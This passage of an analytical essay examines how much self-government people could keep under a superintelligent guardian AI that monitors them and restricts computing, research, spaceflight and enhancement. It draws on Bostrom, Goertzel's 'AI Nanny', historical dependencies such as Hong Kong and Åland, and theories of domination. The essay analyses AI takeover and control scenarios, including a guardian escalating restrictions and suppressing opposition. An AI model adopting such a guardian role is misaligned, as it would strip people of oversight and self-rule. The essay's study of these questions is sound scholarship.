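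Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global economic output. The $140 figure is an assumption about falling prices, not an engineering estimate. He adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

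Encryption would be no defence, because the cameras would see what people typed and read. Countries could not opt out either. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries would have good reason to complain, and an effective world government could force it to comply. For a community under a guardian, the voters' inability to reject the cameras may matter more than the cameras themselves.

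Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and whether mass surveillance would be desirable overall. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and that people who thought they were always on the record might become guarded and conventional. Building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", although he thinks technical safeguards could make abuse harder. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss how conditional Bostrom's argument is, and says that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of threat.

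*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another reply to Bostrom, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This weakens his argument somewhat, but it applies much less to a guardian, because plenty of people who would never destroy a city might gladly build a rival AI if they thought it would free humanity. Bostrom also limits his case to suppressing actions that a very large majority strongly opposes. A ban on rival AIs might not have that much support, and police who enforce an unpopular law can expect less public help and more attempts to break it.

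### A guardian that people design

An AI might monitor people on humanity's behalf. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests building one. His "AI Nanny" would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, online and off, and would control a vast number of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals.

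Goertzel wants the Nanny because he expects technology to let smaller and less skilled groups do ever more damage, and doubts that governments can keep up. He admits that much of his personality rebels against the idea. He writes that the Nanny, like government, would be something offensive that human nature makes necessary.

He would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. It would hand over control of the world within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary.

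These restraints would protect some self-rule if they worked. The majority test comes close to a popular veto, though the Nanny itself would judge what people would have thought. The Nanny would also be instructed to consider whether it was misreading its instructions, but Goertzel concedes that it might misread that instruction too. It would hand power to a more intelligent AI, not back to human governments. Goertzel hopes people will have spent the 200 years learning how to make that successor a good one.

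If the Nanny is kept from growing smarter, it has to stop everyone else from catching up, and it would have more and more to block as people kept learning over two centuries. A guardian that kept improving could ignore more of what humans do each year, because its lead would grow. When critics ask how the Nanny would notice someone building an AI smarter than itself, Goertzel tells them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison is less reassuring because chimps, unlike humans, don't do AI research.

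### Ceilings on what people can do

The Nanny's power to block technologies is a capability limit as well as a form of monitoring. A guardian could impose limits of several kinds:

| Ceiling on | What it would prevent | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training a rival AI | AI tools that the guardian doesn't control |
| Technology | Routes to a rival that need few resources | Whole branches of science and their uses |
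| Spaceflight | Projects far from the guardian's police | New settlements, and the chance to leave |
| Territory | Hidden sites, and access to the guardian's industry | Much of their choice over where to live and build |
| Cognitive enhancement | People who could outwit its police or design a rival unaided | The chance to become more capable than humans are now |

MIRI's draft already contains mild versions of some of these limits. The 16-chip rule caps private computing, and the research ban limits technology. One possible requirement would also mildly limit territory, since every large cluster might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights so that inspectors could reach it.

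Scher and colleagues also considered a much stricter limit, destroying the world's AI chips and closing the chip factories. A country that wanted to build a superintelligence might then need a decade or more to recreate the industry, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose monitoring because it lets people keep using chips for safe purposes. A guardian that cared about human welfare would have the same reason to prefer monitoring.

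Monitoring is enough only if the guardian can detect a dangerous project and stop it before it is finished. If such a project needs six months and a large data centre, a guardian that can act within a day can safely let people own data centres. If one clever person could finish one in an afternoon on an ordinary computer, the guardian would have to watch such computers constantly or take them away. It would also tend to limit capabilities where it couldn't trust its own observations, for instance because it could count chips but not tell what research they were being used for.

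Distance would also lead to more monitoring or tighter limits. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away. If people settled there without any of the guardian's machines, news of a rival AI would take more than four years to get back, and a response would take at least four more to arrive. The guardian could forbid the voyage or send police along.

Even constant monitoring might not be enough for some technologies. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. A few such recipes might be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people invented. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, he writes, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches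 of science that led to it. He finds that example implausible, but takes self-replicating machines more seriously. A guardian spread over many star systems would survive the loss of the Earth, but it might still suppress the same science to protect the people living there.

Cognitive enhancement is a harder case, because the limit would apply to people's own minds. Nielsen observes that brain implants and other ways of raising human intelligence might help people against a rogue AI, but could also create new opportunities for misuse. A guardian would have reason to worry about both. One participant in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that enhanced intelligence and the emulation of human brains on computers could help people trade with AIs. So a limit on enhancement would also keep people from becoming useful enough to bargain with.

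### Closing one route after another

When an enforcer caps large training runs, anyone still determined to build a powerful AI has more reason to spread the work over many small machines or to look for better methods. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting both and watching for approaches that might then replace today's.

Suppose there are three routes to a rival AI: large data centres, networks of small machines, and a new method that runs on almost anything. People always take the easiest route still open. As in the earlier examples, a rival would take 1 per cent of the guardian's future.

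| Routes still open | Chance of a rival | Expected loss | Saved by the latest closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | |
| Small machines and new methods | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| New methods only | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

While data centres are open, restricting small machines saves the guardian nothing, because nobody who wants to build a rival is using small machines. Once it closes the data centres, the same restriction is worth 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its future. The guardian's success in closing the data centres makes the next restriction worthwhile, even though it is no more suspicious than before and follows the same rule.

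On these numbers, each closure also saves less than the one before, which would gradually weaken the case for going further. But the figures apply to a single moment, and research keeps making the last route easier. If the chance of success by new methods rose tenfold, closing that route would save 3 × 10⁻⁹, more than four times what the guardian gained by closing the small-machine route.

### Confinement to the solar system

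If a guardian closed every route it could, people might end up stuck near the Earth with simple technology. Soares and one of his critics touched on this possibility under *But why would the AI kill us?* while arguing about honesty. The critic said most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If AI would probably spare them, the critic argued, then it is misleading to tell them that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, even if humanity loses nearly everything else.

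Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". But he did mean death, and he considered the disagreement off-topic.

Neither Soares nor the critic who proposed the superintelligent police argued that a guardian would confine people. Soares thought confinement unlikely, and the critic thought a guardian could easily avoid it. For a mature guardian, the critic's case is the stronger one. Police who travel with the settlers and understand every experiment remove the problem of distance and most of the need to forbid experiments. But he was talking about what a guardian could safely allow. A young guardian may not have police to spare, and a mature one that doesn't care whether people reach the stars might keep them at home for a very small gain in safety.

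His alternative also replaces limits with monitoring far more intense than Bostrom's neck tags. People could live around other stars and use advanced machines, but several minds far better than their own would watch each of them. Many would probably prefer that to a low-technology life on Earth under lighter supervision, though some might not, and the guardian may well not ask them which they prefer.

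### What could stop the growth

A guardian might stop adding restrictions because it could survive whatever got past them. If its infrastructure were as robust as Soares describes, it could deal with a rival AI after the fact, much as a government deals with a burglary. Bostrom similarly argues that a period of vulnerability for human civilisation can end when new technology makes it affordable to keep an attack from doing unacceptable damage.

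Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always win eventually, because some weapons may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to guard against. Even where defence does win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. These doubts concern human societies, which have to protect fragile bodies and cities. A guardian that kept copies of itself in many places would have less to fear from such weapons, so it might tolerate far more human freedom than a human government could under the same threat.

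Diminishing returns could also stop the growth, but they are a weak constraint by themselves, because a mature guardian would have the resources to take many nearly useless precautions.

They would restrain the guardian more if it also cared about what people lost. In the example of the three routes, suppose it valued people's freedom to use small machines and their freedom to do research at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its future each. It would restrict the machines, because that saves 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but not the research, because that would save only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

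A guardian that weighed each restriction separately might approve every one of them and never notice the combined loss. Losing private data centres, a branch of computer science or the right to settle Mars might hardly affect a community's ability to govern itself, but losing all three could leave its parliament with little of importance to decide.

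## What happened when stronger states let weaker communities govern themselves

Human governments have often had to decide how much freedom to leave a weaker neighbour, colony or defeated enemy. These cases are a rough test of the claim that a stronger power's fears for its security lead it to leave a weaker community with self-rule in name only. Hong Kong fits the claim well. Åland, a group of islands in the Baltic, and three small Pacific states mostly do not, because they have governed themselves for decades while others controlled or limited their defence. Iraq shows what can go wrong when a stronger state insists on inspecting a weaker one, though Iraq was never a self-governing dependency.

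### Lake's two costs

*Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake, 1996) examines why some powerful states form alliances with weaker ones while others rule them. It places these relationships on a line from alliances to empires, according to who holds the *rights of residual control*, meaning the right to decide anything the two sides have not already agreed on.

The stronger state weighs the risk of opportunism against the burden of governing. The weaker side might defect in a crisis or drag its protector into a war. Taking more control reduces that risk, but it requires more officials and troops and tends to provoke resistance.

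The figures in this table are invented. In a protectorate the stronger side runs the weaker one's defence, and in an informal empire it also directs much of what the local government does.

| Relationship | Expected opportunism | Governing | Total | Total if governing costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.01 |
| Protectorate | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6.03 |
| Informal empire | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3.07 |
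| Empire | 1 | 14 | 15 | 1.14 |

When governing costs what it usually does, the protectorate is the stronger state's best choice. If governing becomes almost free, as it would with the cheap AI police that Christiano expects, the empire is much better. Some weak communities may be free today mainly because ruling them is more trouble than it is worth, and they would then lose that protection.

But the possible harm from opportunism could shrink too. If it also fell to a hundredth of its earlier level, every total would fall by the same proportion and the protectorate would be best again. So a guardian's growing strength favours tighter control only if the effort of governing people falls faster than the harm they could do.

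Lake illustrates the theory with Europe after the Second World War. The United States relied mostly on alliances in the west, while the Soviet Union controlled governments in the east and sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In later work, Lake found that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states do. He thinks they trade some sovereignty for protection. Some of them may also spend less because the stronger state would object to a bigger army, but subordination can still benefit the weaker side.

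### Hong Kong before and after 2020

When Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, China promised to leave the territory's capitalist system and way of life unchanged for 50 years. *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990), which China's National People's Congress adopted as the territory's constitution, gave Hong Kong its own government, legislature and final court of appeal. China took charge of defence and foreign affairs, but neither its garrison nor any central government department could interfere in local affairs. Hong Kong was even responsible for writing its own laws against treason, secession and subversion.

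In Lake's terms, though, Beijing held the rights of residual control from the start. Only the Congress could amend the Basic Law, and its Standing Committee had the final power to interpret it. The committee could also invalidate a local law that it thought intruded on central matters. Beijing used these powers fairly sparingly for 23 years.

China's State Council Information Office, in *Hong Kong* (2026), explains why Beijing changed course. In 2003 the Hong Kong government withdrew its draft security law after mass protests, which in Beijing's view left the territory "almost defenseless". In 2019 an extradition proposal set off months of protest, some of it violent. That November, opposition candidates won most seats on the district councils. Beijing believed the opposition planned to win control of the legislature next, block every government bill and then capture the committee that chooses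 Hong Kong's chief executive. Although much of this plan consisted of winning elections, Beijing regarded it as an attempt to seize power with foreign help.

A government's defence of its own conduct is weak evidence of its motives, and Chinese leaders may also have disliked the example a freer city set for the mainland. But the timing fits a security motive. Beijing imposed its own security law on 30 June 2020, about a year after the protests began and before a legislative election due that September. *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020, Hong Kong Government's English translation) changed several of the earlier arrangements.

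| Matter | Basic Law | National security law |
|---|---|---|
| Security legislation | Hong Kong writes it | Beijing wrote it, and it overrides conflicting local laws |
| Beijing's offices in Hong Kong | Must obey local law | Local authorities have no jurisdiction over official acts of the new security office |
| Courts | Independent, with the power of final judgment | The chief executive picks the judges for security cases, and some trials have no jury |
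| Most serious cases | Hong Kong tries them | Beijing can move them to mainland prosecutors and courts |
| Challenges to the government | Residents can go to court | Courts cannot review decisions of the new security committee, which works in secret |

Some of the new controls had modest precedents. Hong Kong's Basic Law already let the chief executive issue certificates that bind the courts on questions of fact about acts of state such as defence. The 2020 national security law extended this power to whether an act involves national security. Article 4 of that law still guarantees freedom of speech, the press and assembly.

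In Hong Kong, the authorities acted against much more than violent protest. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2025) reports that they disqualified pro-democracy legislators, prosecuted 45 politicians and activists for subversion, and changed the election rules to admit only "patriots". The sentences ranged from four years and two months to ten years. Under the new rules, according to the UK Government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), police and then a committee check every candidate, and no one can challenge the committee's decisions in court. Voters directly elect only 20 of the 90 legislators. In December 2025, about 32 per cent of registered voters turned out for those seats, and no pro-democracy candidate stood. A week later, the Democratic Party voted to disband.

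Enforcement also spread. Officials had promised that the law would affect only a "handful" of criminals, but the authorities made 69 arrests in 2025, according to the UK Government. One student was arrested for alleged sedition after handing out flyers calling for an independent inquiry into a fire that killed at least 168 people. Police could now demand passwords from suspects, according to a Human Rights Watch statement republished by the Hong Kong Herald (2026). In June 2026 the government gave the chief executive the power to treat any crime as a national security case, without going through the legislature. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026) reports that a record 27 legislators also sit in one of China's two national political assemblies.

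Some self-rule survives in Hong Kong. In September 2025 the legislature rejected a government bill on same-sex partnerships, the first it had rejected since the election rules changed. Earlier that month a jury acquitted seven people of conspiracy under an anti-terrorism law. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of deepening erosion of rights in Hong Kong* reports that courts have also ruled in favour of gay and transgender people, and that the city is still the world's third-largest financial centre.

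These exceptions are consistent with the claim, because Hong Kong kept more freedom in matters that Beijing did not see as a danger and lost most of its freedom where political power was at stake. Its self-rule is close to nominal, since it still has a legislature and elections, but Beijing decides who may use them to oppose it.

### The Pacific compacts

The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau were once parts of a United Nations territory that the United States administered. Each now has a Compact of Free Association with the United States, which took effect in 1986 for the first two and in 1994 for Palau. All three have their own constitutions, courts and elections, conduct their own foreign affairs and belong to the United Nations. The compacts also give them American money and allow most of their citizens to live and work in the United States.

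In return, the United States has full authority over their defence. It must defend the islands as it would defend itself, and it can keep every other country's armed forces out. The island governments must also refrain from anything that Washington decides, after consulting them, is incompatible with its defence role. An American administration could read that clause very broadly and object to, for example, a Chinese-built port or telephone network. In principle, it would also decide whether its own objection was justified.

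Washington has nevertheless left most of the islands' politics alone. Micronesia has diplomatic relations with China, while Palau and the Marshall Islands recognise Taiwan. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United States in an American court for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. It lost the case but kept its Compact. In 2024 Congress approved about $7 billion in new support for the three countries over 20 years.

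The islands have fewer than 200,000 people in total and pose very little danger by themselves. The United States mainly fears that a rival will put a base there. A base is hard to hide, and the United States can forbid one without controlling schools, courts or elections. In Lake's terms, more control would burden the United States but barely reduce the risk.

Where American military needs were greater, the islands had less choice. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, before the Compact, and it still runs a missile range at Kwajalein. Palau's first constitution allowed nuclear materials into the country only with the consent of 75 per cent of voters. The Compact needed the same majority because Washington wanted access for ships that might carry nuclear weapons, and the Compact fell short in repeated votes. In 1992 Palauans changed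 their constitution to allow approval by a simple majority, and the Compact passed the following year. They made the decision themselves, but their country depended heavily on American money at the time.

### Åland

Åland belongs to Finland and has about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. After Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders campaigned to join Sweden. The Finnish parliament offered them autonomy in 1920, but the islanders rejected it, and the authorities arrested two of their leaders for treason. Finland then had much the same reason to tighten its control as Beijing did a century later.

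In 1921 the council of the League of Nations settled the dispute over Åland by awarding the islands to Finland, on condition that Finland protected the islanders' language, customs and self-government. Ten countries, including Finland and Sweden, then signed a convention that barred military bases and fortifications from Åland and made it neutral in wartime. Finland could still send troops briefly to restore order and lay mines nearby if war threatened.

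Today Åland runs its own schools, health care and police. The Finnish president can annul an Åland law that exceeds the local parliament's powers or affects the security of the state, after hearing from Finland's Supreme Court. Finland therefore has a security veto too, but it has not used it to take over the islands' politics. The terms are also hard to change, because any revision of the autonomy law needs a two-thirds majority in both Finland's parliament and Åland's.

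Åland has kept its autonomy throughout, though its demilitarization has come under strain. Finland put troops and guns on the islands during the Second World War and removed them afterwards, partly because the Soviet Union insisted. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, it kept the islands demilitarized, though some Finns wanted to reconsider.

Demilitarization restricted Finland at least as much as it restricted the islanders. The islanders gave up little that they could have used, while Finland accepted limits that its neighbours had an interest in enforcing. A guardian that agreed to keep its machines out of human territory would be making a similar concession, but it would have no neighbours to hold it to the agreement.

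### Weapons inspections in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with its longer-range missiles, and to admit inspectors. Sanctions would remain until it disarmed. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) explain how Iraq could have had good reason to hide from inspectors even when it had no weapons.

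An arms race, like a war, wastes resources that an agreement could save. States rarely reach one, seemingly because either side could cheat in secret. Inspections could expose cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the suspected state often refuses them because they would also show an enemy how to attack it.

Suppose a secret programme has a chance q of success in a given period. If it doesn't succeed, the inspectors detect it with probability t. The cheater loses its reward for compliance, S, if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, honesty is the better choice when

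(q + t(1 − q)) × S ≥ qG − k

where G is the gain from success and k is what the programme costs. For illustration, let q be 10 per cent, G 50, k 1 and S 8. Inspectors then need to detect at least 44 per cent of unfinished programmes. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, they need to detect 78 per cent. The same holds for a guardian facing a fast route to a rival AI.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections themselves posed no danger, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible. But closer inspection may also help the inspecting side win a war. Suppose that inspections able to catch more than 40 per cent of programmes would reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep its word. No agreement could then satisfy both sides, because inspections must catch at least 44 per cent to deter cheating. If the danger began only at 70 per cent,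 any level between 44 and 70 per cent would make a deal possible.

Iraq had no such middle ground. The Americans needed thorough inspections because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years after it. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and in captured recordings its leaders worry that inspections would endanger the regime.

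American officials largely misread Iraq's resistance as a sign that the country was hiding weapons, and intelligence agencies concluded, without much direct evidence, that its weapons programmes were still running. A guardian could make the same mistake about a human government that wanted to keep some of its affairs private.

Iraq may also have doubted that honesty would be rewarded. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. If Iraq's leaders expected S to be close to zero, inspections could hardly have deterred them, however thorough. This explanation competes with Coe and Vaynman's, though both could be true. They also concede that Iraq planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended, so the American fear, though wrong at the time, was at least partly right about the future.

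Monitoring can expose less than this. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, since spies and reporters could see the ships under construction. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their medium-range land-based missiles. Inspectors at one production site used a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

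A mature guardian would learn little from inspections about how to defeat people that it did not already know, so the added military danger to humans might be small. The political danger could be much larger. Anyone who inspects laboratories, messages and meetings for signs of a rival AI will also learn who opposes the guardian and what they plan to do. The guardian could use that knowledge to break up an opposition movement, even one with no interest in building a rival AI.

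### Conditions that went with lasting self-rule

Relative population explains little of how much the stronger state interferes. China has roughly 190 people for every resident of Hong Kong, and Finland has nearly as many for every resident of Åland. The United States outnumbers its Pacific partners by far more and has interfered with them less than China has with Hong Kong.

What the stronger side feared seems to matter more. In the Pacific and in Åland, the main danger was that an outside power would use the territory militarily. The stronger side could remove most of that danger with a rule about bases and troops, which left local politics almost untouched. In Hong Kong, Beijing feared local politics itself. Any limit that reassured it had to restrict the parties, elections, newspapers and courts that a community uses to govern itself. In Iraq, the feared weapons were closely connected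 to how the regime protected itself.

On this evidence, self-rule under a guardian would be in much more danger if the threat lay in what people discussed, taught and voted for than if a rival AI needed something large and easy to recognise, like a naval base.

The arrangements also differed in who could change them. Finland cannot rewrite Åland's autonomy without the islanders' consent, while Beijing could interpret and amend Hong Kong's constitution alone. Written limits may exist partly because the state already felt safe enough to grant them, though. The League's decision about Åland is better evidence that such limits can help, because Finland accepted it soon after arresting the movement's leaders.

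Four cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. Åland had all three: a limited military danger, foreign guarantees and Finland's democratic government. The Pacific states had at least two of these. Hong Kong also shows that 23 fairly quiet years do not prove an arrangement is safe. The Pacific compacts have lasted longer, but the United States has never faced a movement on the islands that it saw as a threat to its own system of government.

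### Where a superintelligence differs

No human dependency could have built anything that would overpower its protector in every field. The nearest parallel is Iraq's possible nuclear weapons, but even those would only have made Iraq harder to attack, without making it stronger than the United States. The historical cases therefore don't include the danger a guardian would have most reason to fear. They also don't include a guardian so far ahead that nothing people did could seriously hurt it.

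People governing themselves under a single superintelligent guardian would probably also have no outside allies to appeal to and nowhere else to go. Åland could appeal to Sweden and the League of Nations, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want the islands unarmed. Hong Kong's foreign supporters could not stop the 2020 national security law, but Britain could offer many residents a place to live.

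Courts are a weaker safeguard than they look because they rely on officials to obey them. Officials in the United States usually do, partly because other officials, voters and soldiers expect it, and so an American court could hear the Marshall Islands' case. Public opinion restrains governments in a similar way. A guardian made up of many copies of one system might contain nobody inclined to object if it ignored a ruling or public opinion.

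Policing is the remaining difference, and it may not be entirely bad for self-rule. The Hong Kong Herald's text of the Human Rights Watch statement puts the territory's special security budget at a total of HK$18 billion (US$2.3 billion), or about US$300 for each of the 7.5 million residents. Figures from China's security ministry, reported in The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests* (2026), work out to roughly one arrest for every 19,000 residents. Most people adjusted their behaviour without any contact with the security police. Human governments punish a few people to frighten the rest partly because they cannot watch everyone.

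Governments cannot tell which petition will grow into an uprising, so a nervous government is tempted to suppress them all. A superintelligent guardian with several observers for every person could leave petitions alone and wait to act until someone began to build a rival AI. It could permit far more open opposition than Beijing does at the same level of risk. But people would live under much closer observation than anyone in Hong Kong does, and would have to trust the guardian to keep ignoring what it saw.

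## How much self-rule remains under protection and surveillance

A guardian could leave parliaments, courts and tax offices in place and control only the few things it considers dangerous. Whether people would still govern themselves depends on which powers they lost and on what counts as self-government, which political philosophers dispute.

### The powers of a self-governing community

An independent state makes laws, raises taxes, runs a police force, supports research, defends itself, deals with outsiders and can change its own constitution. The guardian's controls would affect some of these powers more than others. The table is a rough guide and assumes a competent guardian that cares only about its own security.

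| Power | Monitoring alone | Limits on computing and research | A veto over security matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making law | Survives | Survives, except on forbidden technology | Survives where the guardian sees no danger |
| Taxing | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives |
| Policing | Survives, alongside the guardian's observers | Local police enforce the limits, or the guardian does | The guardian can overrule the police |
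| Research | Survives, without secrecy | Loses whole fields | The guardian can close any project |
| Defence | Survives against other humans only | Survives against other humans, with weaker weapons | Survives only as far as the guardian permits |
| Outside relations | Survives, without secret talks | Survives | The guardian can block alliances |
| Changing the constitution | Survives | Survives, except for the limits themselves | Needs the guardian's consent where security is at stake |

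People can keep control of taxation under nearly any form of protection and surveillance, because a guardian superintelligence has little reason to care how they divide their money. They are most likely to lose control of defence and constitutional change, which are also the powers that determine who has final authority.

Losing one power can weaken the others. For example, a community without its own AI research would have to rely on the guardian for facts when debating security.

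### A city under three restrictions

A hypothetical city writes all its own laws, with three exceptions. It may not build advanced computers, shield its communications from the guardian, or amend either ban. Voters decide everything else and could abolish private property, establish a church or ban cars.

The ban on shielding would affect more than conspirators. The city could not hide anything from the guardian, including jury deliberations, conversations between lawyers and clients, and the mayor's plans for negotiating with the guardian. The city could still stop neighbours, employers and officials from reading one another's messages, and keep ballots secret from them.

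Germany's constitution is a partial precedent for the ban on amendment. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But it also allows the German people to replace the whole document with one they freely adopt, which the city's voters cannot do.

### Non-interference

One common view of freedom, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous, is that people are free when nobody interferes with them. Moen explains a strict version, in which you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, even if someone has the power to.

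The city does well by this standard. A nurse or a novelist might live there for decades without wanting to do anything the guardian forbids. The guardian bans a few activities, most of which need rare skills.

Surveillance is harder to classify. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that interfering with a person means removing one of their options, replacing it with a different one or misrepresenting it. He counts two versions of an act as the same option if the differences between them don't matter to the person or by convention. Speaking privately and speaking in front of a guardian are therefore different options for anyone who minds being overheard. This means the ban on shielding interferes with many more people than the ban on computers does, although they can still say what they like.

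Future restrictions matter too. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes freedom as non-interference and includes the condition that nobody is likely to restrict the choice. If, for illustration, the guardian has a 1 per cent chance each year of adding another restriction, the city's people are mostly free today but could not count on staying that way, because the chance of at least one more restriction within 50 years is about 40 per cent.

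### Non-domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is the best-known modern defender of a stricter standard. It comes from the republican tradition, which dates to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, *domination* means being subject to a power you don't control that can interfere in your choices, whether or not it does. The Romans' model was a kind master's slave. The slave may do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. Pettit's modern example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out at election time. If the boss is tolerant, she can speak, but she still needs his permission.

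Domination matters most when it reaches what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving home and managing your own affairs. People need enough protection in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A guardian with decisive power could interfere in any choice, and only its own decision limits it to three restrictions. Pettit might not object very much if its power extended only to computers.

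Pettit describes three ways in which a state can dominate its people, and a republic has a remedy for each.

- A state may force people to stay within its borders. A constitution can guarantee the right to leave.
- It may treat individuals differently as it pleases. General laws and independent courts can prevent this.
- It may impose whatever laws it likes on everyone. Voters can limit this by choosing who governs, and by challenging decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

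The city's people could use all these remedies against their own mayor but none against the guardian. They might be allowed to leave, but only for somewhere else under the same guardian. Pettit doesn't blame any particular state for the fact that everyone has to live under some state. A sole guardian could hardly use that excuse, since its own power would be the reason people couldn't escape its rule.

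He also suggests a test for whether popular control is good enough. If the state builds a prison near your home, you should have reason to think this was bad luck and not the result of anyone's ill will. If the guardian closes a chemist's laboratory, that may well be bad luck too, but her only evidence is the guardian's own assurance.

The city is unfree by this standard even if the guardian never acts. It would be unfree even if nobody there knew the guardian existed, because Pettit thinks people can be dominated without realising it. But he does not think a mere possibility dominates anyone, and the possibility that someone will build a guardian one day gives no machine power over people now.

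Critics think this standard counts too many people as dominators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reviews several of their examples, including a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would, and a devoted carer who could easily harm a patient. If the capacity to interfere is enough, both are dominators. One answer is to count only what people can do without risking punishment. The giant and the carer would both risk arrest if they harmed anyone, but nobody could punish a superintelligent guardian, so these examples give little reason to exempt it from the standard.

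Another critic, the philosopher Niko Kolodny, thinks the real evil is having to live as other people's inferior. As Pettit reports his view, only individual human beings can be one another's superiors or inferiors. On that view, a machine could dominate the city without making anyone in it an inferior. But the citizens' main complaint would probably be that the guardian could close their parliament tomorrow, and Kolodny's standard doesn't capture that very well.

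### Collective self-determination

The political theorist David Miller describes self-determination as a people's ability to decide its own laws and policies, free from outside domination. This standard applies to the community as a whole. Some versions of it allow outsiders to set limits if the people have enough say over them.

*Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (Stilz 2024) bases the value of collective self-determination on each person's interest in avoiding "alien coercion", which is coercion unrelated to that person's own judgements and values. Anna Stilz, a political theorist at Berkeley, voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American election but accepted the procedure that gave George W. Bush the presidency, so his policies were not imposed on her in the way they would have been if a foreign army had installed him.

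However, not everyone can complain of alien coercion. If you try to stab someone and they hold you back, you have no grounds to object that they are imposing their will on you. The same could apply to a group that builds an AI capable of killing or enslaving its neighbours. On Stilz's account, a ban on rival AIs might therefore not deprive the city of anything it had a right to.

Her own subject is a future climate authority that could overrule states, which she argues would be legitimate if it met four conditions. Its rules must be necessary for cooperation that morality requires and secure equal self-determination for everyone. Its laws must be at least minimally just. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples must have authorised it. Finally, the authority must leave each people room to organise its institutions around its own priorities.

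The city's guardian might meet every condition except authorisation. A free vote could authorise it, if people understood what they were approving. But such a vote would be hard to trust if the guardian could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960) addresses the similar problem of how to tell when a colony has become fully self-governing. A territory can pass the test while remaining in free association with a stronger state, as the Pacific islands now are with the United States. But its people must have chosen the association through an informed and democratic process, be able to settle their internal constitution without outside interference, and remain free to change the territory's status later. The city fails the test because it cannot reopen the terms, even if its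 people would happily have agreed to them.

The verdicts change if the city gains a right to repeal the restrictions.

| Standard | No right of repeal | The guardian could ignore a repeal | The guardian could not stop a repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Mostly free | Mostly free | Mostly free |
| Non-domination | Unfree | Unfree | Free, if people can check the guardian's other powers too |
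| Collective self-determination | Not fully self-governing | Self-governing while the guardian respects the vote | Self-governing |

### Sparrow's argument

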